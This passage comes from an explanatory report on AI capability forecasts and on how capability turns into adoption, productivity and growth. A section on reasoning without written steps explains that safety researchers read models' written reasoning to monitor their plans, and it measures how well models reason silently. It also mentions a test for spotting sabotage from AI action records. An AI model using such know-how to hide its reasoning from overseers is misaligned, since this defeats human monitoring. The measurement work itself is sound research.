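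The largest revision followed METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that speedup by November at less than 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

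| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | — | 2030 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's earlier median for the AI researcher comes from a statement that Zvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The last two rows are for a harder milestone than the rows above, so the move towards earlier dates is larger than it looks.

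METR's measured doubling time changed much less than these dates did. The dates moved mostly because the group changed its assumptions about the required level and about how much AI would speed up its own development. The November dates also depend on how much one trusts a report whose key evidence Anthropic removed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

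Lifland and colleagues' forecasts differ by more than a year depending on the method. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, while extending staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November, gives February 2027.

### How *AI 2027* compares with events

The scenario also contained many smaller predictions, which its authors have graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to 75%, and the August update gives a range of 70 to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027.

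The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken curve the group originally published.

The other results are mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. AI research sped up much less than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo had decided that their starting figure for the speed-up was too high, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

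An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable, putting progress about a month behind schedule at the end of September 2025. The forecasters also found most of their own descriptive predictions on pace, though these are easier to satisfy than numerical ones. One example was AI assistants that could order food but struggled to attract users.

By August 2026, some of the larger social and political developments in the scenario had not happened. China's government, for example, didn't appear to have consolidated the country's AI projects. The authors said their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, although they suspected that the survey they had chosen measured it poorly.

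### Full working days and parity with experts

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made two predictions for 2026 in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He extended METR's trend and expected models to work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. He also expected at least one model to match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, based on OpenAI's GDPval, which compares AI's office work with that of professionals.

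METR's estimated time horizons passed the eight-hour mark earlier than he forecast. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so reaching eight hours by the end of June 2026 required a doubling about every six months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR's alternative fit puts that model just under eight hours, but Claude Mythos Preview was at roughly 16 hours by May, so there is little doubt that the forecast came true on METR's tasks.

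However, the phrase "work for full days" implies more reliability than METR's chart measures. A model with an eight-hour horizon still fails half of its eight-hour tasks, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about four hours. A manager who expected a model to work dependably for full days would have been disappointed in mid-2026.

Models reached the predicted level on GDPval a year early. GPT-5 had won or tied 39% of its comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9%. It lost the other 29%, so it won more than it lost unless over 40% were ties. GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

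| Model | Released | Wins or ties against professionals on GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 12% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83% |

The published GDPval series is now hard to continue. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the successor. A gain on a different test can't be added to the old scores, so a forecaster who set a threshold of, say, 95% on the original GDPval may never learn when AI crossed it.

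Like Schrittwieser, Todd (2025) set a date that now looks cautious. Todd extended METR's long-run trend and expected models to handle multi-week tasks half the time by late 2028. From one working week in November 2026, the horizon would double to two weeks by about March 2027 at the current pace.

### Matching the best human forecasters

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI models and people on the probabilities they give for future events. In October 2025 the institute fitted a straight line to the best models' scores and projected that they would match superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

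Results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, suggest that this was about right or slightly late. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the contest, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Luck can decide a single tournament, so Ben Wilson's December comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is more informative. In it, a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie.

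The gap was about as small in spring 2026, down from 20 points a year earlier. On this evidence, teams of bots caught up with teams of professionals roughly six months before the projected date. But Metaculus asks different questions, scores them differently and combines ten bots into a team. Its results suggest that ForecastBench's date is reasonable, but they don't show that a single model has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench itself.

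### Reasoning without written steps

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it to see what a model is planning. *Think Fast*, a study published earlier in 2026, measured what models can do when they have to answer immediately, again using the 50% time horizon. The median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

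GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed the first of these levels in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The time horizon of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was about 3 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute independently estimated 30 minutes for Astra on mathematics alone.

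The crossing is likely, but the estimate depends heavily on which tests are included. Astra got at least 98% of the answers right on 10 of the 37 tests, and the collection has few long problems that it fails. A curve fitted to the short-answer tests gives an estimate of 2.5 hours. The researchers considered that misleading, so they added ten imaginary tests and assumed that Astra would fail every problem in them. These problems would take people between 2 and 96 hours. The estimate dropped to 19 minutes. Leaving out the tests that no longer separated easy problems from hard ones gave 9 minutes.

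Astra's horizon also varies widely between individual tests. On the 16 where it can still be measured, it ranges from 15 seconds for a number puzzle to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from a record of an AI's actions, with a median of only two or three minutes. The median excludes the tests Astra has mastered, so it understates the overall horizon. Astra also scored an average of almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged horizon. The *Think Fast* trend, fitted to models up to April 2026, rose too slowly to predict a jump that large.

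### Forecasts that came out too high

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, have been wrong in the other direction. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used past data from 38 models to compare six ways of predicting test scores. They chose a two-step method that predicts a new model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating.

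They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench problems by the beginning of 2026. They thought this might be too low, because the method ignored recent gains from letting models think for longer. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Forecasters in a 2025 survey on AI progress had predicted 88%. *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

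The error of six percentage points is larger than it sounds because each point is harder to gain near the top of a test. In log-odds, the gap between 81% and 87% is slightly larger than the improvement from 74.5% to 81%, which took about five months, so Pimpale and colleagues' predicted date was about half a year too early. Testing their method on past data didn't prevent this, partly because a method can predict well across 38 models of all kinds and still be wrong about the next few frontier models.

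### The record so far

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | One-month tasks at 50% success in mid-2029 | One-week tasks by November 2026 | Slope too slow |
| Todd, 2025 | Multi-week tasks at 50% by late 2028 | One-week tasks by November 2026 | Slope too slow |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Superhuman coder, medians from October 2027 to January 2032 | Not yet settled | Required level unknown |
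| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Slope too fast |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026 | 81% | Slope too fast |
| Schrittwieser, September 2025 | Full working days by mid-2026 | 12 hours in February 2026, at 50% success | Slope slightly slow; wording stronger than the measure |
| Schrittwieser, September 2025 | Parity with experts by the end of 2026 | Reached on GDPval in December 2025 | Slope too slow |
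| ForecastBench, October 2025 | Parity with superforecasters in November 2026 | Tie with professionals on Metaculus by spring 2026 | Small, but on a different test |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Slope too slow |
| *Think Fast*, 2026 | 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 | Slope too slow |

Most of the dates in the table were too late, but the rows aren't independent. Four of them depend on METR's time horizon, which has grown faster since 2024, so all four were too late for the same reason. The two SWE-bench forecasts were too early. Forecasters therefore can't correct for these errors by moving every date a year earlier.

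### Early about the consequences?

*AI 2027* was too early on research speed and events in China, but revenue came in slightly ahead of its forecast. Forecasters in the 2025 survey underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half and overestimated the SWE-bench score. These results don't consistently support the common claim that forecasts based on trends predict test scores too late and their effects too early.

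When METR's chart first came out, many readers took its forecast of one-month software tasks within five years to mean that AI would be able to replace most office workers by then. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* warned against this reading at the time because the tasks were so tidy. METR's longer tasks scored an average of 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, compared with 9 to 15 for writing a good research paper. The essay also argued that the chart was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That argument has held up less well than the warning about tidy tasks, because the trend has since sped up.

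A forecast can depend more on the choice of tasks and success rate than on the date. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, a contributor to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected AI's 50% horizon to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, and its 90% horizon to reach hours or days. People who remember only one of these figures will judge the forecast very differently depending on which one they remember.

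People also remember forecasts because they came true. Schrittwieser's post might have been forgotten if progress had stalled in early 2026, and nobody keeps a list of the blog posts that extrapolated a trend and were wrong. Fame distorts the record too, since *AI 2027* is far better known than FutureSearch's median of January 2032, although both came from the same project. The 2025 survey is a fairer test of forecasters than a set of well-known predictions because it recorded all respondents' answers to the same questions before the results were known. Its respondents were too optimistic about one benchmark and too pessimistic about revenue.

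## Once AI is good enough for a task, how soon is it used?

Going by METR's trend, AI has been good enough for the checked version of the bookkeeping job since April 2025. A firm with one bookkeeper could still have good reasons to do the job by hand. Before AI can take over the job, someone has to connect it to the firm's records, give it the information it needs, deal with any legal requirements and decide how far to trust the results.

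*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) separates capability from use by giving each generation of AI a release date and a later date when people began using it widely at work. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the paper dates wide use of chatbots to March 2023, about four months later. Reasoning models also took about four months, from September 2024 to January 2025. AI agents reached wide use in January 2026.

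Those gaps are probably short because employees can start using a chatbot without asking anyone. Firms have been much slower. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, only 18% of firms were using AI in any business function three years after ChatGPT's release.

### Set-up costs

Suppose AI gets four reconciliations out of five right and the bookkeeper's $50 check catches every error. Each job costs $100 on average, including the time she spends redoing failures, compared with $200 by hand. But the firm must first pay $12,000 to connect the AI to its accounts, test it on old jobs and train the staff. The system lasts three years.

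If F is the set-up cost and N is the number of jobs it covers, the break-even success rate with a perfect check becomes

p* = (AI attempt + check + F/N) / cost by hand

| | One small firm | Owner of five companies | Group with 100 subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliations a year | 12 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Set-up cost per job | $333 | $67 | $3 |
| Break-even success rate | impossible (over 100%) | 63% | 32% |
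| Result over three years at 80% success | $8,400 loss | $6,000 gain | $348,000 gain |

The small firm would lose money even if the AI never made a mistake, because the set-up alone costs more per job than the bookkeeper does. The group recovers its $12,000 in about five weeks. Even if connecting 100 sets of accounts cost ten times as much, the group would break even within a year.

A better model solves the small firm's problem only if it also makes the set-up cheaper. A software company could also solve it by building the connection once and selling it to thousands of small firms. If the company charged $30 a job, the small firm would save $70 on each job from the first month.

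Surveys find that larger firms use AI more, which is the pattern set-up costs would produce. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with under 20% of firms with four or fewer. The gap is growing for AI agents, which usually take more work to connect than a chatbot. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were using agents beyond the pilot stage, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

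But large firms would show higher AI use in the Census figures even if set-up were free, because a firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI. If each department had a 5% chance of using AI, a firm with four departments would have a 19% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with ten would have a 40% chance.

### Information the test supplies for free

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the MIT survey of workplace tasks, gave the models everything they needed in the prompt. But at the small firm, someone has to find the missing statement, export the ledger and explain that one customer always pays two invoices together. If this takes the bookkeeper two hours per job, at $50 an hour, it cancels the $100 saving.

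Some of this work needs doing only once. The bookkeeper could spend a week writing down what she knows, which would add $2,000 to the set-up cost but nothing to the cost of later jobs. But someone would still have to deal with missing receipts every month.

### Who is allowed to do it, and who trusts it?

Dominski and colleagues split a tax preparer's work into parts, including gathering the client's documents, calculating taxable income, talking to the client and authorizing the return. An AI that calculates perfectly still can't take legal responsibility for the return. They say people keep part of a task when it requires legal authority, physical presence, personal trust or expert judgment that is hard to put into words.

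A legal requirement for human review can reduce the saving from AI without removing it. Suppose AI got 99.9% of reconciliations right. A job would cost about $15 without review, including the average loss from errors. If the law required the $50 check, the job would cost about $60, still far below the $200 it costs without AI. The requirement would remove more of the saving if the reviewer had to repeat most of the work.

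Trust also takes longer to build at a small firm. Letting the AI work unchecked is justified only after 78 correct jobs in a row. The group with 100 subsidiaries can collect these in less than a month, but the small firm would need six and a half years, and several new models would come out by then. The small firm could instead test each model on old reconciliations, if it has kept enough of them and knows the right answers.

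Staff don't always use AI after their organisation introduces it. In August 2026, 49% of US employees said their organisation had introduced AI, but only 32% said they used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 26% said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for it. In organisations with AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were 1.7 times as likely to be frequent users. Managers' support may lead employees to use AI more, or managers may become supportive once their teams find it helpful.

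### When it pays to wait

Rapid progress can give a firm a reason to delay. Suppose each year's models are easier to connect, so that the $12,000 set-up cost falls by two thirds a year, to $4,000 and then to $1,333. A firm that intends to keep using AI should wait another year if

fall in set-up cost over the year > savings lost by waiting

The owner of five companies would save $6,000 a year by starting now. Waiting a year gives up that $6,000 but cuts the set-up cost by $8,000, leaving the owner $2,000 better off. Waiting a second year would cut the set-up cost by only $2,667, less than the $6,000 given up, so the owner should start after one year. The small firm, which would save just $1,200 a year, should wait two years. The group would lose $120,000 by waiting one year and should start immediately.

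All three firms could therefore have the same crossing date but start using AI up to two years apart. If set-up costs fell by only 10% a year, the owner of five companies would also start at once. So faster progress in AI can bring the crossing date forward but lengthen the wait between that date and actual use.

A firm has a reason to put off an expense only if that expense will fall. A collection of old jobs with known answers will be just as useful for testing next year's model, so the firm loses nothing by preparing it now. There is little direct evidence on how many firms delay deliberately and how many are just uninterested or too busy.

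### Radiology

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The following year, a Stanford team reported that its program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. Radiologists are still in demand. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that employment in radiology will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

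A shortage of products doesn't explain this. Of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, 1,041 are for radiology. However, approvals show what hospitals may buy, not how many hospitals use these devices or on what share of their scans.

One obstacle is that the early tests covered a small part of the job. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray also looks for tumors, broken ribs and signs of heart failure. If a program finds only pneumonia, the radiologist still has to examine the whole image and then review the program's answer too. If the scan takes ten minutes to read and the answer takes two minutes to review, the program adds 20% to the work. The program saves time only if the radiologist can safely skip or shorten some of the reading.

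Radiologist Andrew Moriarity makes a similar point in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). He notes that self-driving cars at first needed twice as many people as ordinary ones, and thinks AI in healthcare is closer to where those cars were in 2010 than to where they are now.

Approval adds years before a medical product is used. CNN reports an estimate of around eight years for development, clinical testing and FDA approval together. At that pace, a product begun in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released, would reach hospitals in 2026.

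Demand for scans has grown as the population ages, so radiologist employment figures are weak evidence about how much hospitals use AI. If AI cut the time per scan by 20% while the number of scans rose by 25%, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* cites a federal projection that the US will have only 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. AI would have to raise each radiologist's output by 11% to close that gap.

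Radiology's delays may not apply to office work, because no regulator has to approve a bookkeeping program and mistakes rarely endanger lives. But narrow tests are a problem in both fields. An AI that matches bank payments to invoices perfectly may still not be good enough to do the whole reconciliation.

### Heavy use before reliability

At OpenAI, use of AI grew quickly while agents were still failing more than half of the longer tasks. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, up from about $600 in mid-August, the figure in its September report. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day.

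The most likely explanation is that most failures do little harm. When an agent's code crashes or fails a test, the researcher finds out quickly, no customer suffers, and the agent can try again. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a project where errors were similarly easy to catch. Agents rewrote a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome. When the team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 fragments, the two agreed more than 99.8% of the time.

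Some failures are harder to find. The agents in that project and seven others couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and the researchers shifted much of their effort from writing code to verifying it. TechRadar reports that work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can also contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. Easy checking is therefore only part of the explanation.

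OpenAI also avoids most of the obstacles that other firms face. It makes the models itself, so it doesn't have to negotiate with a supplier, and its staff know how to connect the models to their own systems. It pays what the computing costs, not the list price. At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If a researcher cost the company that much, the agents would have to double the researcher's output to pay for themselves.

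The researchers evidently value the agents highly. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trades were hypothetical, and the answers don't measure how much more research the company gets done. Elsewhere, about 20% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said the expense of running AI had already restricted their organisation's use of it.

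### How far use has spread

Estimates of AI use in 2026 run from 16% to nearly 90%, because surveys ask different people about different things.

| Figure | Who answered | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of US business establishments, late 2026 | Businesses, in a Census Bureau survey | Any use in the past two weeks, in any business function |
| 16% of US employees, August 2026 | Employees, in a Gallup poll | Daily use at work |
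| 37% of organisations, May–June 2026 | Managers and staff, in a McKinsey survey | Any contribution to operating profit, in the respondent's opinion |

The 25% figure is Goldman Sachs's estimate from the Census data, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026). It gives every firm equal weight, so a small restaurant that used a chatbot once to write a menu counts the same as a large bank that uses AI in every department. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted firms by their number of employees, the rate of AI use in late 2025 and January 2026 was 32%, compared with 18% unweighted. Among firms that used AI, most used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over.

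Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out much office work. It then changed the question to cover any business function, so a chart that joins the old and new figures exaggerates the growth in AI use.

Surveys of workers give higher numbers than surveys of firms, because workers may use AI without their employer knowing or counting it. In late 2025, 18% of firms reported using AI, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Gallup's figures depend heavily on how often someone must use AI to be counted as a user. In August 2026, 53% of employees used it at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. A year earlier, those shares were 45% and 10% (Kemp, 2025, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily use ranges from 44% of employees in technology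 to as little as 8% in other industries.

McKinsey's 37% measures a later stage of adoption, and it hasn't risen since 2025. The same survey found that nearly nine in ten organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function. That is far above the Census figure, partly because more than a third of the respondents work for organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. The 37% could have stayed flat while profits grew at the firms that already benefited, but the share that credits AI with at least 5% of operating profit and calls its effect significant also stayed at about 6%. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, thinks organisations are increasingly limited by how much change they can absorb, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

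Firms' own plans have become a fairly good guide to how many will be using AI half a year ahead. Businesses surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 overestimated the growth: they thought the proportion of AI users would rise by more than a quarter over the next six months, but it rose by only 14%. By the end of 2025 they were much more accurate. Just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed (2026), which describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans for the first half of 2025 also matched what firms then did. But these are totals, which can match even if many firms that planned to start using AI didn't and others started without having planned to.

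## What does a capability curve say about productivity, growth and jobs?

A firm that uses AI to do its reconciliations and checks the results might cut the cost of each from $200 to $100. The gain in national output depends on how much the country spends on reconciliations, which a capability curve doesn't measure.

### The cost-share rule

Economists often start with an accounting rule:

gain in output ≈ share of all costs affected × saving on those costs

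Suppose AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 30%, and those tasks make up 5% of an economy's costs. That saves 1.5% of all costs, and the freed workers and equipment can raise total output by about 1.5%. If firms take ten years to adopt the AI, this one-time gain raises growth by about 0.15 percentage points a year for those ten years, and then growth returns to its old rate.

The formula doesn't include the speed of AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months instead of every seven, the 1.5% gain may arrive sooner, but it will be larger only if AI can lower more of the economy's costs or lower them further. To estimate either, a forecaster needs data on wages, prices and adoption, which METR's chart doesn't include.

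The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this rule in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) gives his result as about 0.06% a year and the result in a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel as about 1%. Aghion and Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices, such as how much work AI affects. The two estimates, made in the same year, therefore differed more than tenfold even though the economists did not disagree about the slope of a capability curve.

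The rule is accurate only for small changes. As a task gets cheaper, its share of costs usually shrinks, and further savings on it matter less. If the cost of an AI attempt at a $200 job falls from $10 to $1, that tenfold improvement saves only another $9.

### Weak links

A weak link is a task that AI doesn't speed up and that therefore limits the output of the whole process. Suppose the bookkeeper spends half her week on reconciliations and the other half talking to clients. If AI makes the reconciliations g times faster, the number of clients she can serve is multiplied by

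1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / g)

She can serve 1.33 times as many clients if reconciliations take half as long, and 1.82 times as many if they take a tenth as long. Even if they take no time, she can serve only twice as many, because each client still needs the same amount of conversation. Going from ten times faster to a thousand times faster raises her output by just 10%.

The limit is less strict if she can do more of one kind of work to make up for less of the other. In July, METR (2026) used a formula that allows for this to estimate how much faster coding helps an AI researcher:

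gain = (βg^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When σ is zero, the researcher needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If coding takes half the time and becomes ten times faster, the gain is 1.8-fold at an elasticity of zero, 2.3-fold at 0.5, 3.2-fold as it approaches 1 and 5.5-fold at 2. The elasticity is high if a researcher can run a hundred quick experiments instead of spending a week choosing the best one. METR didn't know the right value for AI research, so it tried a range.

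### The Jones–Tonetti model

Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply weak links to the whole US economy. They first ask what would happen if machines could suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, then

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table gives the gain for three sets of tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP. Jones and Tonetti use roughly half of all pay, or a third of GDP, to represent cognitive work.

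| Share of GDP automated | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and report an 18% gain from automating a third of GDP, one percentage point below what the formula gives. In a later article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones gives an example in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%, according to the blog Conversable Economist, written by the journal's managing editor. The 19% matches the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2.

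These gains are small partly because the formula leaves the freed workers idle. In the one-third example, moving the office workers into physical jobs would double the number of people doing physical work. If they were as productive as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. Retraining that many people would take years, so 19% may be closer to the immediate effect.

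In the full model, which describes growth over time, firms use either people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Likewise, if the deployment threshold is the point where AI just breaks even, the economic gain on the crossing date is zero.

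Growth then feeds on itself. Higher output pays for more research, which improves machines, which take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds:

- In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, their estimate for US private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth.
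- In the fast version, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The fast version is sensitive to small revisions. In slides from a talk in May, Jones shows growth reaching 13%, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates to 2040. The fast version has also overestimated growth so far. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year per person, but total US GDP grew by only about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025.

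Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can never do 5% of tasks, unlimited output of the other 95% raises GDP about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow version, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so we couldn't tell which one the economy was on from the next few decades of GDP figures.

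### How firm are the inputs?

Jones and Tonetti had no historical record of which tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in past years. They call this a "heroic measurement". The tool estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, in private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had gone half as fast as the tool estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

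They also calculate a number, Φ, for how strongly growth feeds on itself. It applies when people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1% a year and the slow version's Φ of 0.95, long-run growth is 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. With a Φ of 0.90 it would be 9%, and with a Φ above 1 growth would explode. The historical data put Φ so close to 1 that they can't determine what happens in the long run. They are more informative about the next few decades, when growth in the slow version stays close to 2% a year whatever happens later.

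### The case for much faster growth

Cunningham's main objection to most academic forecasts is that they assume AI won't improve. Acemoglu's estimate, for example, depends on what AI could do at the time. By METR's measure, the best models' time horizon has grown from minutes to about a working week since GPT-4. If the affected share of costs rose from 5% to 40% and the saving from 30% to 50%, the cost-share rule would give a gain of 20% instead of 1.5%, though the rule is only a rough guide for gains that large.

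Cunningham found only two detailed economic forecasts that allow for AI that can do all human work. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP triples in 15 years, or about 7.6% growth a year. In the other, from Epoch AI's GATE model, AI automates all work by 2034 and world output grows tenfold by then, or about 29% a year counting from 2025. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth. In both forecasts, wages rise at first, then collapse once AI can do all work.

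The strongest reply to Jones and Tonetti is that AI can take over the weak links too. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of their model, including the idea that bottlenecks limit output, but still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, with robots doing general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy, and the low elasticity of substitution between human and machine work would hardly matter.

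Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies several ways the model could underestimate AI:

- Research improves machines in general, but in practice companies have a strong incentive to aim it at whatever is holding output back.
- The model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own development.
- AI could act as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, while the human workforce grows slowly.
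- Better machines might make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, whereas in the model a task belongs to either people or machines.

Coey hasn't built a model with these changes, so there is no estimate of how much each would add.

Robots are the weakest part of the argument for a date around 2030. Bayesian Investor cites METR's curve and claims that the pattern extends to physical work. But METR found that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than in programming. Jones notes in the May slides that self-driving cars have been in development for more than 20 years since they first completed a US government race in 2005. If robots improve as slowly as self-driving cars have, physical work could hold back growth long after AI can do most office work.

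In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but he expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### What do the two sides disagree about?

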